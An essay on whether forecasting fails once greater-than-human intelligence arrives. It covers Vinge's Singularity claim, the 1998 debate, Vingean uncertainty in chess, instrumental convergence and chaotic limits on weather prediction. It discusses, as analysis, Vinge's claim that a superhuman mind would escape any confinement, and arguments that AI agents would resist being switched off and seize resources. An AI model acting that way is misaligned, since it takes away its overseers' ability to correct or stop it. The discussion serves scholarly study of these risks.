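# Whether forecasting has a limit at greater-than-human intelligence, and how forecasters have handled transitions without precedent

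## What is the claim that forecasting fails at greater-than-human intelligence?

The unknowability claim is that people cannot foresee the world that will follow the creation of minds more intelligent than their own. It comes from Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He presented it at a NASA symposium in March 1993 in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which predicted that technology would make such minds possible within thirty years and called their arrival the Singularity. In mathematics and physics, a singularity is a point at which a function or theory stops giving a defined answer. Vinge thought human history was approaching a similar point.

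The claim is about forecasting and does not depend on whether or when greater-than-human intelligence will be built. A person can expect such intelligence soon and still think its effects are predictable, or doubt that it will ever exist and still agree that it would end prediction.

The claim has a strong form and a mild form. In the strong form, people living before greater-than-human intelligence arrives can know nothing useful about the world after it. In the mild form, they can know something, but less than they could know about an equally distant future without such minds. One reliable forecast about the world after that arrival would refute the strong form, but the mild form could still be true even if there were many. Vinge asserted the strong form several times but, often in the same piece, reasoned as if only the mild form were true.

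### From a rejected story to a NASA paper

Vinge first encountered the problem while writing fiction. "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), the first story he sold in the United States, was about artificially amplified intelligence, and he proposed a sequel in which the amplified mind would be human. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it. The Lifeboat Foundation quotes his reply from Vinge's account: "Sorry — you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In a later note on the story, reproduced in the forum post *Vinge law*, Vinge explained that he had simply extended a technological trend and reached a point he could not describe. He wrote that a clever man like Mark Twain could have predicted television, but a dog never could.

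In Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025), James Wallace Harris objects to Campbell's verdict by pointing out that Campbell himself had published A. E. van Vogt's *Slan* and other stories about superhuman minds. Harris also answers the dog comparison by noting that a dog may not understand a person reading a book, but still understands a good deal about the people it lives with. That is a fair point against the strong form of the claim. His examples are less helpful to his case, because the superhumans he finds easy to imagine are people who need less sleep or learn languages very fast, and he grants that Arthur C. Clarke's far stranger ones are almost impossible to imagine. A story also only has to be believable, so even many good ones are weak evidence that anyone can forecast.

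Vinge first used the word "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He followed it with a short column in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes the column's central passage, which compares the coming transition to the centre of a black hole and predicts that the world will pass far beyond human understanding. Vinge concluded that novelists who set a story more than a century ahead need a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for readers to follow. His own space novels use a similar device. He told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that their "Zones", regions of the galaxy that limit how far technology can go, were meant to keep the setting intelligible.

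Vinge made the argument at length in his 1993 paper, which lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, while humans can test ideas in their heads, thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such tests faster still would differ from us as much as we differ from animals, and that they would build better machines on a shorter timescale. Writers of technically careful science fiction had been the first to feel this, as an "opaque wall across the future".

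That argument gives two reasons why forecasting would fail. The first is speed, because developments people had placed a million years off might arrive within a century. Speed alone would leave a forecaster about as badly off as anyone who tries to see very far ahead. The second is the source of the inventions. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge said that the future would be in some sense unknowable because the creative impetus would no longer come from us. That claim depends on what Vinge called "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality from ours, rather than "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

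Vinge's wording varies on how much can be known beyond the Singularity. The NASA paper describes it as a point where "our models must be discarded". In the revised version, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote "our old models", which allows for new ones. Two years later he told *Wired* that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", a remark recorded in Elon University's database of predictions. He told Blaschke that the world after the Singularity was intrinsically unknowable, but later in the same conversation he called it "probably unknown".

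Vinge made forecasts about it anyway. In the abstract of the 1993 paper, he predicted that the human era would end. In the body, he expected minds that exchange information at very high rates and can copy and merge parts of themselves, and he counted human extinction among the possible outcomes. He also argued that no one could keep such a mind locked up, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers will eventually find some way out. He admitted that he had only analogies to go on, but he still offered "best guesses", which is inconsistent with the strong form of the claim.

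### What von Neumann and Good had said

Vinge named two forerunners. The first is the mathematician John von Neumann, and the evidence is one sentence in his obituary. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing an "essential singularity" in history "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, and it is unclear which of the two men said what. Ulam does not mention superhuman minds. He also does not say that the future is unforeseeable, although Vinge later read the sentence that way. The claim that human affairs will not continue in their present form is itself a forecast, and a rather bold one. Broderick (2012) complains that people who cite this conversation often deny Vinge due credit for the idea, and the text of the obituary gives him a good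 case.

The second forerunner is the British statistician I. J. Good, who had described the runaway improvement in machine intelligence that Vinge relied on. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make, if it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists two earlier sources for parts of the idea: a 1951 text in which Alan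 Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers quickly and at some stage to take control, and a 1959 text in which Good himself described the explosion.

Good put the limit on prediction in a different place. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use very large artificial neural circuits, and he believed that a theory of the brain would partly explain its behaviour. He gave up only on the later machines, which other machines would design: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His limit therefore starts one generation after the first ultraintelligent machine and covers the principles of a design. He did not extend it to the whole world in which the machines would operate.

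### Three theories under one word

By the 2000s, "the Singularity" referred to several theories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, separated them into schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He gave each school a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so we can date new technologies with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
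| Event Horizon | Minds beyond the human level will make the future different in kind | To know what a superhuman mind would do, you must be at least as smart, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Minds that improve minds create a feedback loop | The loop runs away and ends in minds orders of magnitude beyond ours, before it meets physical limits | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

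The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose someone extends the historical curve of computing power past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict the state of the world in 2099. According to the strong Event Horizon claim, this prediction is impossible because it requires outguessing a mind smarter than the forecaster's. According to the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, the prediction is wrong because progress will leave the old curve as soon as machines do the research. Yudkowsky describes both of these conflicts. The third follows from his definitions. Someone who is confident that an intelligence explosion will reach enormous intelligence is predicting what happens after superhuman intelligence arrives, which the strong Event Horizon claim says no one can do.

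Vinge used all three ideas in 1993. He dated the threshold from the steady improvement of computer hardware, took the runaway from Good, and added the wall. The three are consistent as long as the curve stops at the threshold. He also said the threshold might never come. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, he wrote, the hardware curves would flatten in the early 2000s and there would be no runaway.

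### When, what, and what then

Yudkowsky's table also helps with a confusion in most arguments on the subject. People ask when the threshold will come, what the new minds will do, and what the world will be like afterwards, and treat an answer to one question as an answer to the others.

Forecasters can still estimate when greater-than-human intelligence will arrive, because until then humans are doing the inventing, and forecasters can use trends, costs and the opinions of engineers. Vinge never considered the date unknowable, and he predicted a range of years for it.

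Yudkowsky's summary of the strong claim uses an example from chess to illustrate the claim about the new minds' actions. To predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you would have to play at its level. This is convincing as a statement about moves.

The strong claim then extends from the moves to the whole future, which requires the further premise that whoever cannot predict the actions cannot predict the results either. Chess casts doubt on this premise, since a spectator who has no idea of Deep Blue's next move may still bet sensibly on who wins. The premise was already in dispute by 1998, when several writers debated Vinge's claim in print. Conversely, even complete knowledge of what one superhuman mind intends would not reveal the state of a world that contains many such minds, along with humans, weather and accidents.

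### What counts as a successful forecast

Ulam also reported that most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics that led to the Second World War, and about military events during it, proved "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once, and he was wrong. We can't tell from this whether he was a good forecaster, because Ulam didn't list the guesses, give any probabilities, or mention what an ordinary newspaper reader would have expected at the time.

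A forecast that others can check has a deadline, a probability, and a description of the event precise enough for two people to agree later on whether it happened. Such forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score for one forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over all their forecasts, with lower scores being better and zero being perfect.

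Invented numbers can show how one confident mistake would affect von Neumann's score. Suppose he made four forecasts about the war at a probability of 0.8, and all four events happened. Each scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Suppose also that "extremely likely" meant 0.9 for the calamity that never came, which scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. His average is then (4 × 0.04 + 0.81) / 5 = 0.194, only a little better than the 0.25 he would have scored by answering 0.5 to all five questions. With 0.6 on the calamity, his average would have been 0.104.

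The shrug is very easy to beat. A fairer test compares the forecaster with a baseline, a simple rule such as "no change", "the trend continues" or "as often as in the past". Suppose some kind of upheaval strikes one country in ten per decade. A person who knows only this, and gives every country a probability of 0.1, scores 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. An expert who studies each country closely and scores 0.15 does better than the shrug but worse than the rule.

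The rule is also perfectly calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often the events happen. It gives each upheaval a 10% chance, and 10% of them occur. But it doesn't help identify which country is in danger. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little about the case at hand, so they also need to beat the baseline.

A quantity's prediction horizon is how far ahead it can be forecast better than a simple baseline would. The strong form of the unknowability claim is that no quantity that matters has a horizon reaching past the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. The mild form is that some horizons do reach past it, but forecasts across that threshold score worse than forecasts over the same number of years without such a threshold.

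A baseline can also mislead because it comes from the past, which is the problem Vinge's remark about old models raises. If the rate of upheaval jumps from one in ten to one in two, a forecaster who keeps saying 0.1 will score 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41 on average, worse than the 0.25 of a forecaster who always says 0.5.

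## Can a forecaster predict an agent more intelligent than itself?

Vinge's second reason for giving up on forecasting was that inventions would come from minds of a different quality from ours. That reason holds only if a lesser mind cannot predict a greater one. In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) tried to prove that it cannot. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals.

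His proof works by contradiction. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. That person can then make the same decisions, and anyone who can make the same decisions is as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the assumption must be false.

The proof establishes less than its title suggests, because it reaches a contradiction only if the person matches the superintelligence on every decision. If that is impossible, the person must get at least one decision wrong but might still get nearly all of them right. Chess players of very different strength agree on many moves, such as recapturing a queen, and the better player may win through three or four moves that the other would never have found. Yampolskiy acknowledges that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible,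 and writes that his result only limits how good it can get.

Making the same decisions as a machine also doesn't prove equal intelligence, because someone who learns each of the machine's moves in advance can play as well without being any cleverer. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a former website about AI alignment and mathematics, limits the rule to domains too complicated for perfect play and to forecasters without machine aid. In noughts and crosses, a superhuman player could not surprise most adults, because they already know the best replies.

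A reader's comment under the article objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its program with pencil and paper, though the reader grants that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second. A person who checked one position per second without sleeping would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search, and over a thousand years to reproduce a three-minute move, which is far too late to forecast it. The objection is correct in principle, since a person could understand each step, and it shows that the limit concerns time and computing power.

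The proof does not cover the results of an agent's actions. Yampolskiy's own examples are Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, and the game-playing program AlphaZero. Their developers did not know what each system would do next, but they knew it would try to win.

### Sure of the winner, unsure of the move

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure which actions a more capable agent will take but fairly sure what result it will reach. A thought experiment with two chess players shows how this is possible, even though the actions alone produce the result.

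Suppose someone watches Deep Blue play chess and assigns a probability to every legal move before each of its turns. If there are 20 legal moves and the watcher has no idea which is best, each gets 5%. The watcher is perfectly calibrated, because Deep Blue always plays exactly one of the 20. A second player, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random, using the watcher's probabilities. The watcher's forecast for the next move is the same for both players, but any sensible watcher would bet on Deep Blue to beat a grandmaster and on RandomBlue to lose to almost anybody.

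Strictly speaking, those beliefs are inconsistent. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each conditional on the moves before it. If the watcher's probabilities accurately described Deep Blue, then against the same opponent each possible game would occur equally often with either player, so the two players would win equally often. The watcher doesn't notice the conflict because nobody can multiply out all the possible games. Their confidence in Deep Blue comes from separately knowing that it compares moves by how likely they are to lead to a win.

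The same knowledge changes what the watcher should conclude from a surprising move. A move that looks bad probably is bad if RandomBlue played it, and the watcher should expect RandomBlue to lose sooner. But if Deep Blue played it, Deep Blue has probably found something the watcher missed and is more likely to win than the watcher had thought.

Chess also has a formula for how sure the watcher should be. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess federations use, in which a player's expected score is

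*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where *d* is the player's rating advantage, and a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. With a 400-point advantage, the exponent is −1, so *E* = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With 800 points it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. If we ignore draws and treat *E* as the probability of a win, a forecaster who states that probability will have an average Brier score of *E*(1 − *E*)² + (1 − *E*)*E*², which simplifies to *E*(1 − *E*).

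| Rating advantage | Expected score | Average Brier score for the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

As the stronger player pulls ahead, its moves get harder to forecast but the result gets easier. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that a forecaster's surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence. That may be roughly right for moves, at least until the forecaster can only treat every legal move as equally likely, but it is backwards for results.

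The table has two limitations that matter outside chess. First, ratings come from past games, so the formula doesn't help with an agent that has never played. Second, the formula gives confident predictions only when the players' ratings are far apart. If two superhuman programs have equal ratings, a spectator can only give each a 50% chance, however far both are above any human. Similarly, if we know only that a group of agents all outclass us, we might predict that we would lose to any of them, but we couldn't predict which of them would beat the others.

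### What chess supplies and the world does not

Deep Blue's spectators know its goal exactly. Yampolskiy points out that in harder cases, people may know a system's goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". A forecast that the system will succeed then gives very little information, because many different worlds would count as success.

Even knowing an agent's precise goal doesn't tell a forecaster most of what people want to know. A chess spectator usually cares only about who wins, but outside chess it matters a great deal how an agent reaches its goal. Yampolskiy notes that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state, and that most of them are unsafe or have unwanted side effects. Someone could correctly forecast that a machine will eradicate a disease and still have no idea what harm it will do in the process, or to whom.

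Chess also has fixed rules that both players know completely. Outside chess, a more intelligent agent may know facts that we don't, and use them in ways we couldn't recognise as promising even if we saw them in advance. Yampolskiy uses Arbital's term for this, "strong cognitive uncontainability", and quotes its historical example that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen the methods of the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain. The example is useful because it shows that a gap in knowledge can be enough to prevent prediction, even without a gap in intelligence.

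Some of Vinge's readers thought he meant something close to this all along. *Re: The Singularity*, a July 1998 post to the Extropians mailing list, where people discussed radical technologies, argues that Vinge worried about being unable to imagine the possibilities, not about being unable to predict which one will come true. People in 1798 couldn't have made that prediction for 1898 either. A chess spectator can list every legal move, even without knowing which is best, and so doesn't face the problem Vinge had in mind.

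The weather and other chaotic systems limit every forecaster, however intelligent, so that difficulty has nothing to do with being outclassed.

### The 1998 debate

The most useful debate about Vinge's claim took place in September 1998. Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, organised it because he thought conversations about the Singularity never stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied, and the discussion continued on the Extropians list for two weeks.

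The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims: extremely fast progress, superintelligence, and unpredictability. He thought the first two could be true and the third false, and he regretted that people had made unpredictability part of the definition. He also pointed out that if the strong form of unpredictability is true, nobody has any reason to try to make the transition go well, because nobody can anticipate what present actions will lead to. This is a good reason to hope the strong form is false and to check it carefully before accepting it, but it isn't evidence against it.

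Hanson disputed Vinge's comparison of our understanding of superhuman minds to a goldfish's understanding of us. The comparison assumes that any mind is baffled by one that is sufficiently more intelligent. Hanson thought a goldfish fails to understand us because it apparently can't think abstractly, whereas humans can, and also have general language and several sciences of mind. Even if understanding superhuman minds requires new concepts, he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us. He added that groups already understand things that none of their members do. So he expected prediction to remain possible, though limited by the usual "fog of possibilities".

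Hanson's reply works well against the claim that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible, but less well against the claim that they are unpredictable. A patient teacher could probably have explained a nuclear reactor to Isaac Newton, but Newton had no such teacher and could not have forecast a reactor. Forecasters have to work out the concepts before the minds that use them exist. Hanson's best evidence that they can is how much researchers had learned about quantum computers within a few years of taking them seriously, when hardly any such machines existed.

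The programmer Hal Finney used the animal comparison differently. In a post collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he asked whether insects can predict humans in the terms that matter to insects. Many insects can, such as butterflies, which avoid large animals, including people, some of whom would catch them. Lice and cockroaches have thrived by living with us. Finney concluded that we might predict some simple aspects of superhuman behaviour without coming close to understanding it.

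That weakens the analogy as an argument for the strong form, but it is less reassuring about a first encounter. Natural selection shaped those instincts over a very long period, as insects that responded badly died out. The instincts did not help when people invented synthetic insecticides, which is the sort of event a forecaster would most want to predict.

The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and said that an event is predictable to some degree whenever we have reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. For example, before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. By that standard, Nielsen found it "ridiculous" to claim that we can make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI, though he accepted that predictions might become much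 less reliable.

### How far Vinge retreated

In his reply to the commentators, Vinge observed that people used to object mainly to the idea of human-level machines, whereas this group objected mainly to unknowability. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong form of unknowability, but he defended the mild form as "still very credible".

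Vinge also described a kind of superhuman mind that he found increasingly plausible. Most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious, and perhaps the same would be true of a superhuman one. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a person's, but it would draw on an enormous amount of unconscious processing, much like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge thought such a mind would be fairly easy to imagine. It might still be hard to predict, since most of its thinking would be intuitive and we already have trouble predicting the people we know best.

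In a later message to the list, Vinge repeated his view that superhuman intelligence could plausibly arrive if technical progress continued for another few years, and that progress would then become "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson had already written that it was hard to object much to this wording. He saw the remaining disagreement as one about timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants and their world would be very hard to envision after another billion years of technical progress, but few accepted Vinge's suggestion that a comparable change could happen within a few years. On this reading, the main obstacle to forecasting is the speed of change.

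The debate ended inconclusively. Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to mean little more by "singularity" than that big changes would come with superhumans. Yudkowsky, who also took part, argued that people could usefully discuss how a specific AI would behave, but that "battling analogies" was basically unresolvable. The debate's many analogies to goldfish and insects support his point. Brand's *Non-Singularity scenarios* summarises a later talk in which Vinge again called the other side of the transition unknowable.

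However, the participants had suggested several things a forecaster might know about more intelligent agents without being able to follow their reasoning, and each suggestion is worth testing separately.

### Physical law

Nielsen proposed working out what no agent can do. Special relativity implies that a faster-than-light signal would let people send messages into their own past, so very likely no agent can send one, however intelligent it is. In his second example, two groups of researchers proved in 1982 that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. So forecasters can discover new limits on future technology without new physics, and without knowing what the technology will be. Computer science provides similar limits, because some problems provably require impractical amounts of computation.

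We may, however, have the laws wrong. In his reply to the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, Vinge suggested that some barriers we regard as immutable may be misconceptions. Our confidence in a barrier should depend on how well we understand the subject. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that chemistry is so well understood that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Human psychology is far less well understood, so we should be much less confident about what a superhuman mind couldn't persuade people to do.

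A bigger problem is that physical law excludes so little. We can use it to conclude that no probe launched today can reach the nearest star in under four years, whoever builds it, but not to predict whether anyone will launch one. Nielsen conceded that constraints of this kind are "arguably not so interesting", and he wasn't sure that we could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, which people already have trouble forecasting.

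### Competition

Bostrom suggested that if many independent agents compete, economic rationality should make some of their behaviour predictable. The forecaster doesn't need to understand any agent's plans, because agents that waste resources lose ground to agents that don't, and the less wasteful agents eventually hold most of the remaining resources.

Suppose two kinds of agent start with equal resources, and one kind's holdings grow by 10% a year while the other's grow by 5%. After 50 years the ratio between them is (1.10/1.05)^50, which is about 10, so the faster-growing kind holds about 91% of the total. A forecaster can predict this from the two growth rates without knowing how either kind invests.

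The calculation holds only if there are several agents, their growth rates stay different for a long time, and none of them can seize everything at the start. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several competing agents, in which case the forecast doesn't apply. The example also takes the growth rates as given, whereas a real forecaster would have to find out which habits lead to growth in an economy nobody has seen. Competition can support general statements, such as "most surviving agents will not squander energy", but it's a poor guide to what they will spend the energy on.

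### The goals that designers choose

Deep Blue's programmers could forecast its success because they had written its goal. Bostrom thought forecasters might be able to predict what superintelligences would do to the world in the same way. He reasoned that people would make the first superintelligences, or become them by improving their own minds, so these superintelligences should have the values their creators gave them unless somebody made a serious mistake. They would also have the technology to reshape the world to fit those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time, and predict that the world will settle into the state that best satisfies one of those values. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis".

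This would be a very detailed forecast if it worked, but each step is doubtful. It holds only "unless somebody made a serious mistake", and the chance of such a mistake is one of the main things a forecaster would want to estimate. Assuming there was no mistake is also less natural for current AI systems than it was for Deep Blue, because developers now shape a system's behaviour mainly by training it on examples and feedback. They have to infer the system's aims from its behaviour, and an inference drawn from familiar situations may fail in unfamiliar ones.

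Bostrom himself noted that even someone who knows the winning value may be unable to work out what it implies. If the agents want as much pleasure as possible, for example, we have no idea which physical arrangement of matter would produce the most. This is a harder form of the chess problem, because a spectator who knows that Deep Blue's goal is checkmate can at least recognise checkmate.

Designed-in goals are still the most informative of these sources when they are available. They are also the only source that people can improve, by building systems whose goals they can inspect before running the systems. Arbital points out that an agent building its own successor has to approve the design without knowing the exact actions it will lead to. If such approval can ever be justified, it must be possible to predict some things about a more intelligent agent from its design alone.

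### Instrumental convergence

The last proposal is meant for cases where the agent's goal is unknown. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would tend to share some intermediate goals. An agent that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to make paperclips would both get less done if they were switched off and more done if they had more energy, so both have a reason to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom stated the idea in general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called it instrumental convergence. His list of intermediate goals also included keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own intelligence and developing better technology.

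Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital of how this could help an observer. If we found a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could reasonably guess that it was moving electrical power efficiently from one place to another, even if we never learned what the power was for.

To illustrate the reasoning behind the thesis, suppose an agent can bring about any one of ten final states. Being switched off leads to one of them, while staying on keeps the other nine within reach. If we know nothing about what the agent wants, and so treat each state as equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 90% chance that its favourite is among the nine. We can therefore predict with some confidence that it will avoid being switched off, but, as with Deep Blue, we have no idea which of the nine states it will choose.

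However, the 90% figure depends on how we count the states. If we treat the nine states as minor variations on three, the probability falls to 75%, and if we treat them as one, it falls to 50%. We can't tell from the agent's behaviour up to that point which count is right. Designers also don't pick goals at random. They may train a system to accept being switched off, in which case the calculation no longer applies.

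Recent work in philosophy has made these doubts more precise. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what rational agents with randomly selected desires would tend to do. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's desires, and towards choices that leave more choices open later. He found no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the results give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that machine superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe. In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney accepted that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubted that it helps much with prediction. The claim was meant to let us predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals, but often we can't tell which option gives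 it more power until we know what it wants to do with that power.

These criticisms leave room for forecasts of tendencies, but they count against confident universal claims. Yampolskiy makes such a claim at the end of his paper on unpredictability, where he writes that instrumental goals are "universal", that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on them, and that they might all reduce to a single drive to become as intelligent as possible. Gallow's results don't support that. Bostrom's forecast that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light has a similar weakness. Physics limits the speed, but the forecast also assumes that the agent will want more resources than it already has.

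Tarsney makes an exception for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Convergence is more predictive for them, because that much power would serve almost any goal. Even then, forecasters could predict only that such an agent would try to gain control. Bostrom warned in 2012 that an agent might pursue one of these common aims in ways that would not readily occur to us.

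## What could no forecaster predict, however intelligent?

A more intelligent forecaster would overcome many of the difficulties of predicting a superhuman agent. Others would remain even for a superintelligence, because they come from the way the world works or from the act of forecasting itself. They limit how far ahead a superintelligence could plan and how much anyone could know about a world that contains one.

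### Errors that keep doubling

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Even if the system is deterministic, a forecaster who measures its starting state slightly wrong will eventually make badly wrong predictions. In *Predictability*, Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues derive how long that takes.

Let δ be the error in the initial measurement and λ the rate at which errors grow, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. After a time *t*, the error has grown to about δe^(λ*t*). The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, the largest the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δe^(λ*T*) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives

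*T* ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If Δ is the typical error of a simple baseline, *T* is the prediction horizon.

Because of the logarithm, better measurement helps very little. Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, so that λ = (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who starts with an error of 0.1 degrees and can tolerate an error of 3 degrees can forecast about 10 days ahead. Thermometers a thousand times more accurate would add (ln 1000)/0.35, or about 20 days. Forecasting a year ahead would require shrinking the initial error by a factor of more than 10^53. Such precision makes no physical sense, since temperature is an average over the motion of many molecules.

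Intelligence doesn't appear in the formula. A more intelligent forecaster might reduce δ by building better instruments, but couldn't change λ, which is a property of the system. The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the system's laws perfectly, so real forecasters do worse.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives pinball as an example. A ball bounces between three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm apart, on a frictionless board. Every bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's path by about 5. If the ball's starting position is uncertain by the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, then after 12 bounces the uncertainty is 5^12 × 10^−10 metres, or 2.4 cm. By then nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

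AI Impacts treats the width of an atom as a quantum limit on how precisely the ball can be placed, but the uncertainty principle allows much finer placement of something as heavy as a steel ball. The mistake hardly affects the conclusion, because placing the ball a million times more precisely would make only eight or nine more bounces predictable.

### Lorenz's finite horizon

Under this formula, a forecaster can still see as far ahead as they like if they make the initial error small enough. If errors double every two days, each halving of the initial error adds two days to the forecast. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made this kind of chaos famous in 1963 with a model of three equations. In 1969 he argued that the atmosphere is harder to predict, because a fluid that moves on many scales at once has a finite forecast horizon, which no reduction in the initial error can extend.

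Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the argument with a simple series. Errors in the eddies inside a cloud double faster than errors in the cloud, which double faster than errors in a storm a thousand kilometres wide. Suppose a weather model can forecast storms 7 days ahead, and its only errors come from details smaller than the spacing of its grid. Halving the spacing confines the errors to smaller details, where they grow twice as fast, so the improvement adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days. Even an infinitely fine grid would give only

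7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

The ratio of one half is only an illustration. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* uses a scaling law for turbulence in which each step takes 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63, times as long as the one before. If the first step still takes 7 days, the total is about 19 days. The horizon is finite for any constant ratio below 1.

No one has proved that real fluids behave like this. Palmer notes that no one knows whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, have the property, and that the question is connected to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) found support for it in atmospheric simulations and the record of weather forecasts, but only as an approximation and only some of the time. Forecasters can often tell in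 advance which days will be less predictable by running many forecasts from slightly different starting states and seeing how quickly they diverge.

Lorenz's model has also had critics. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that the model combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with an energy distribution that doesn't suit it. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggested that errors in the large-scale pattern, which better observation could reduce, may often spoil a forecast before the smallest eddies do. In a letter printed in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, critics replied to Palmer that a literal butterfly could not cause a tornado, because friction between molecules would damp out such a small disturbance. They don't deny that forecasts in Lorenz's models have a finite range.

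In Lorenz's theory, how far ahead the weather can be forecast depends on the scale of the motion. He estimated limits of about an hour for individual cumulus clouds, a few days for travelling weather systems, and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

### Testing the two-week limit

Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged that figure with GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on past records. They ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere, compared it with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In 61 cases fitted over a longer period,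 the forecasts still had detectable skill after 33 days.

Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because each adjustment required knowing the outcome. Vonich and Hakim presented them as proof that a model can follow the real atmosphere for a month from some starting states. If small-scale errors impose a two-week limit, no such states should exist.

But the adjustments might instead have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a model with a different design, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

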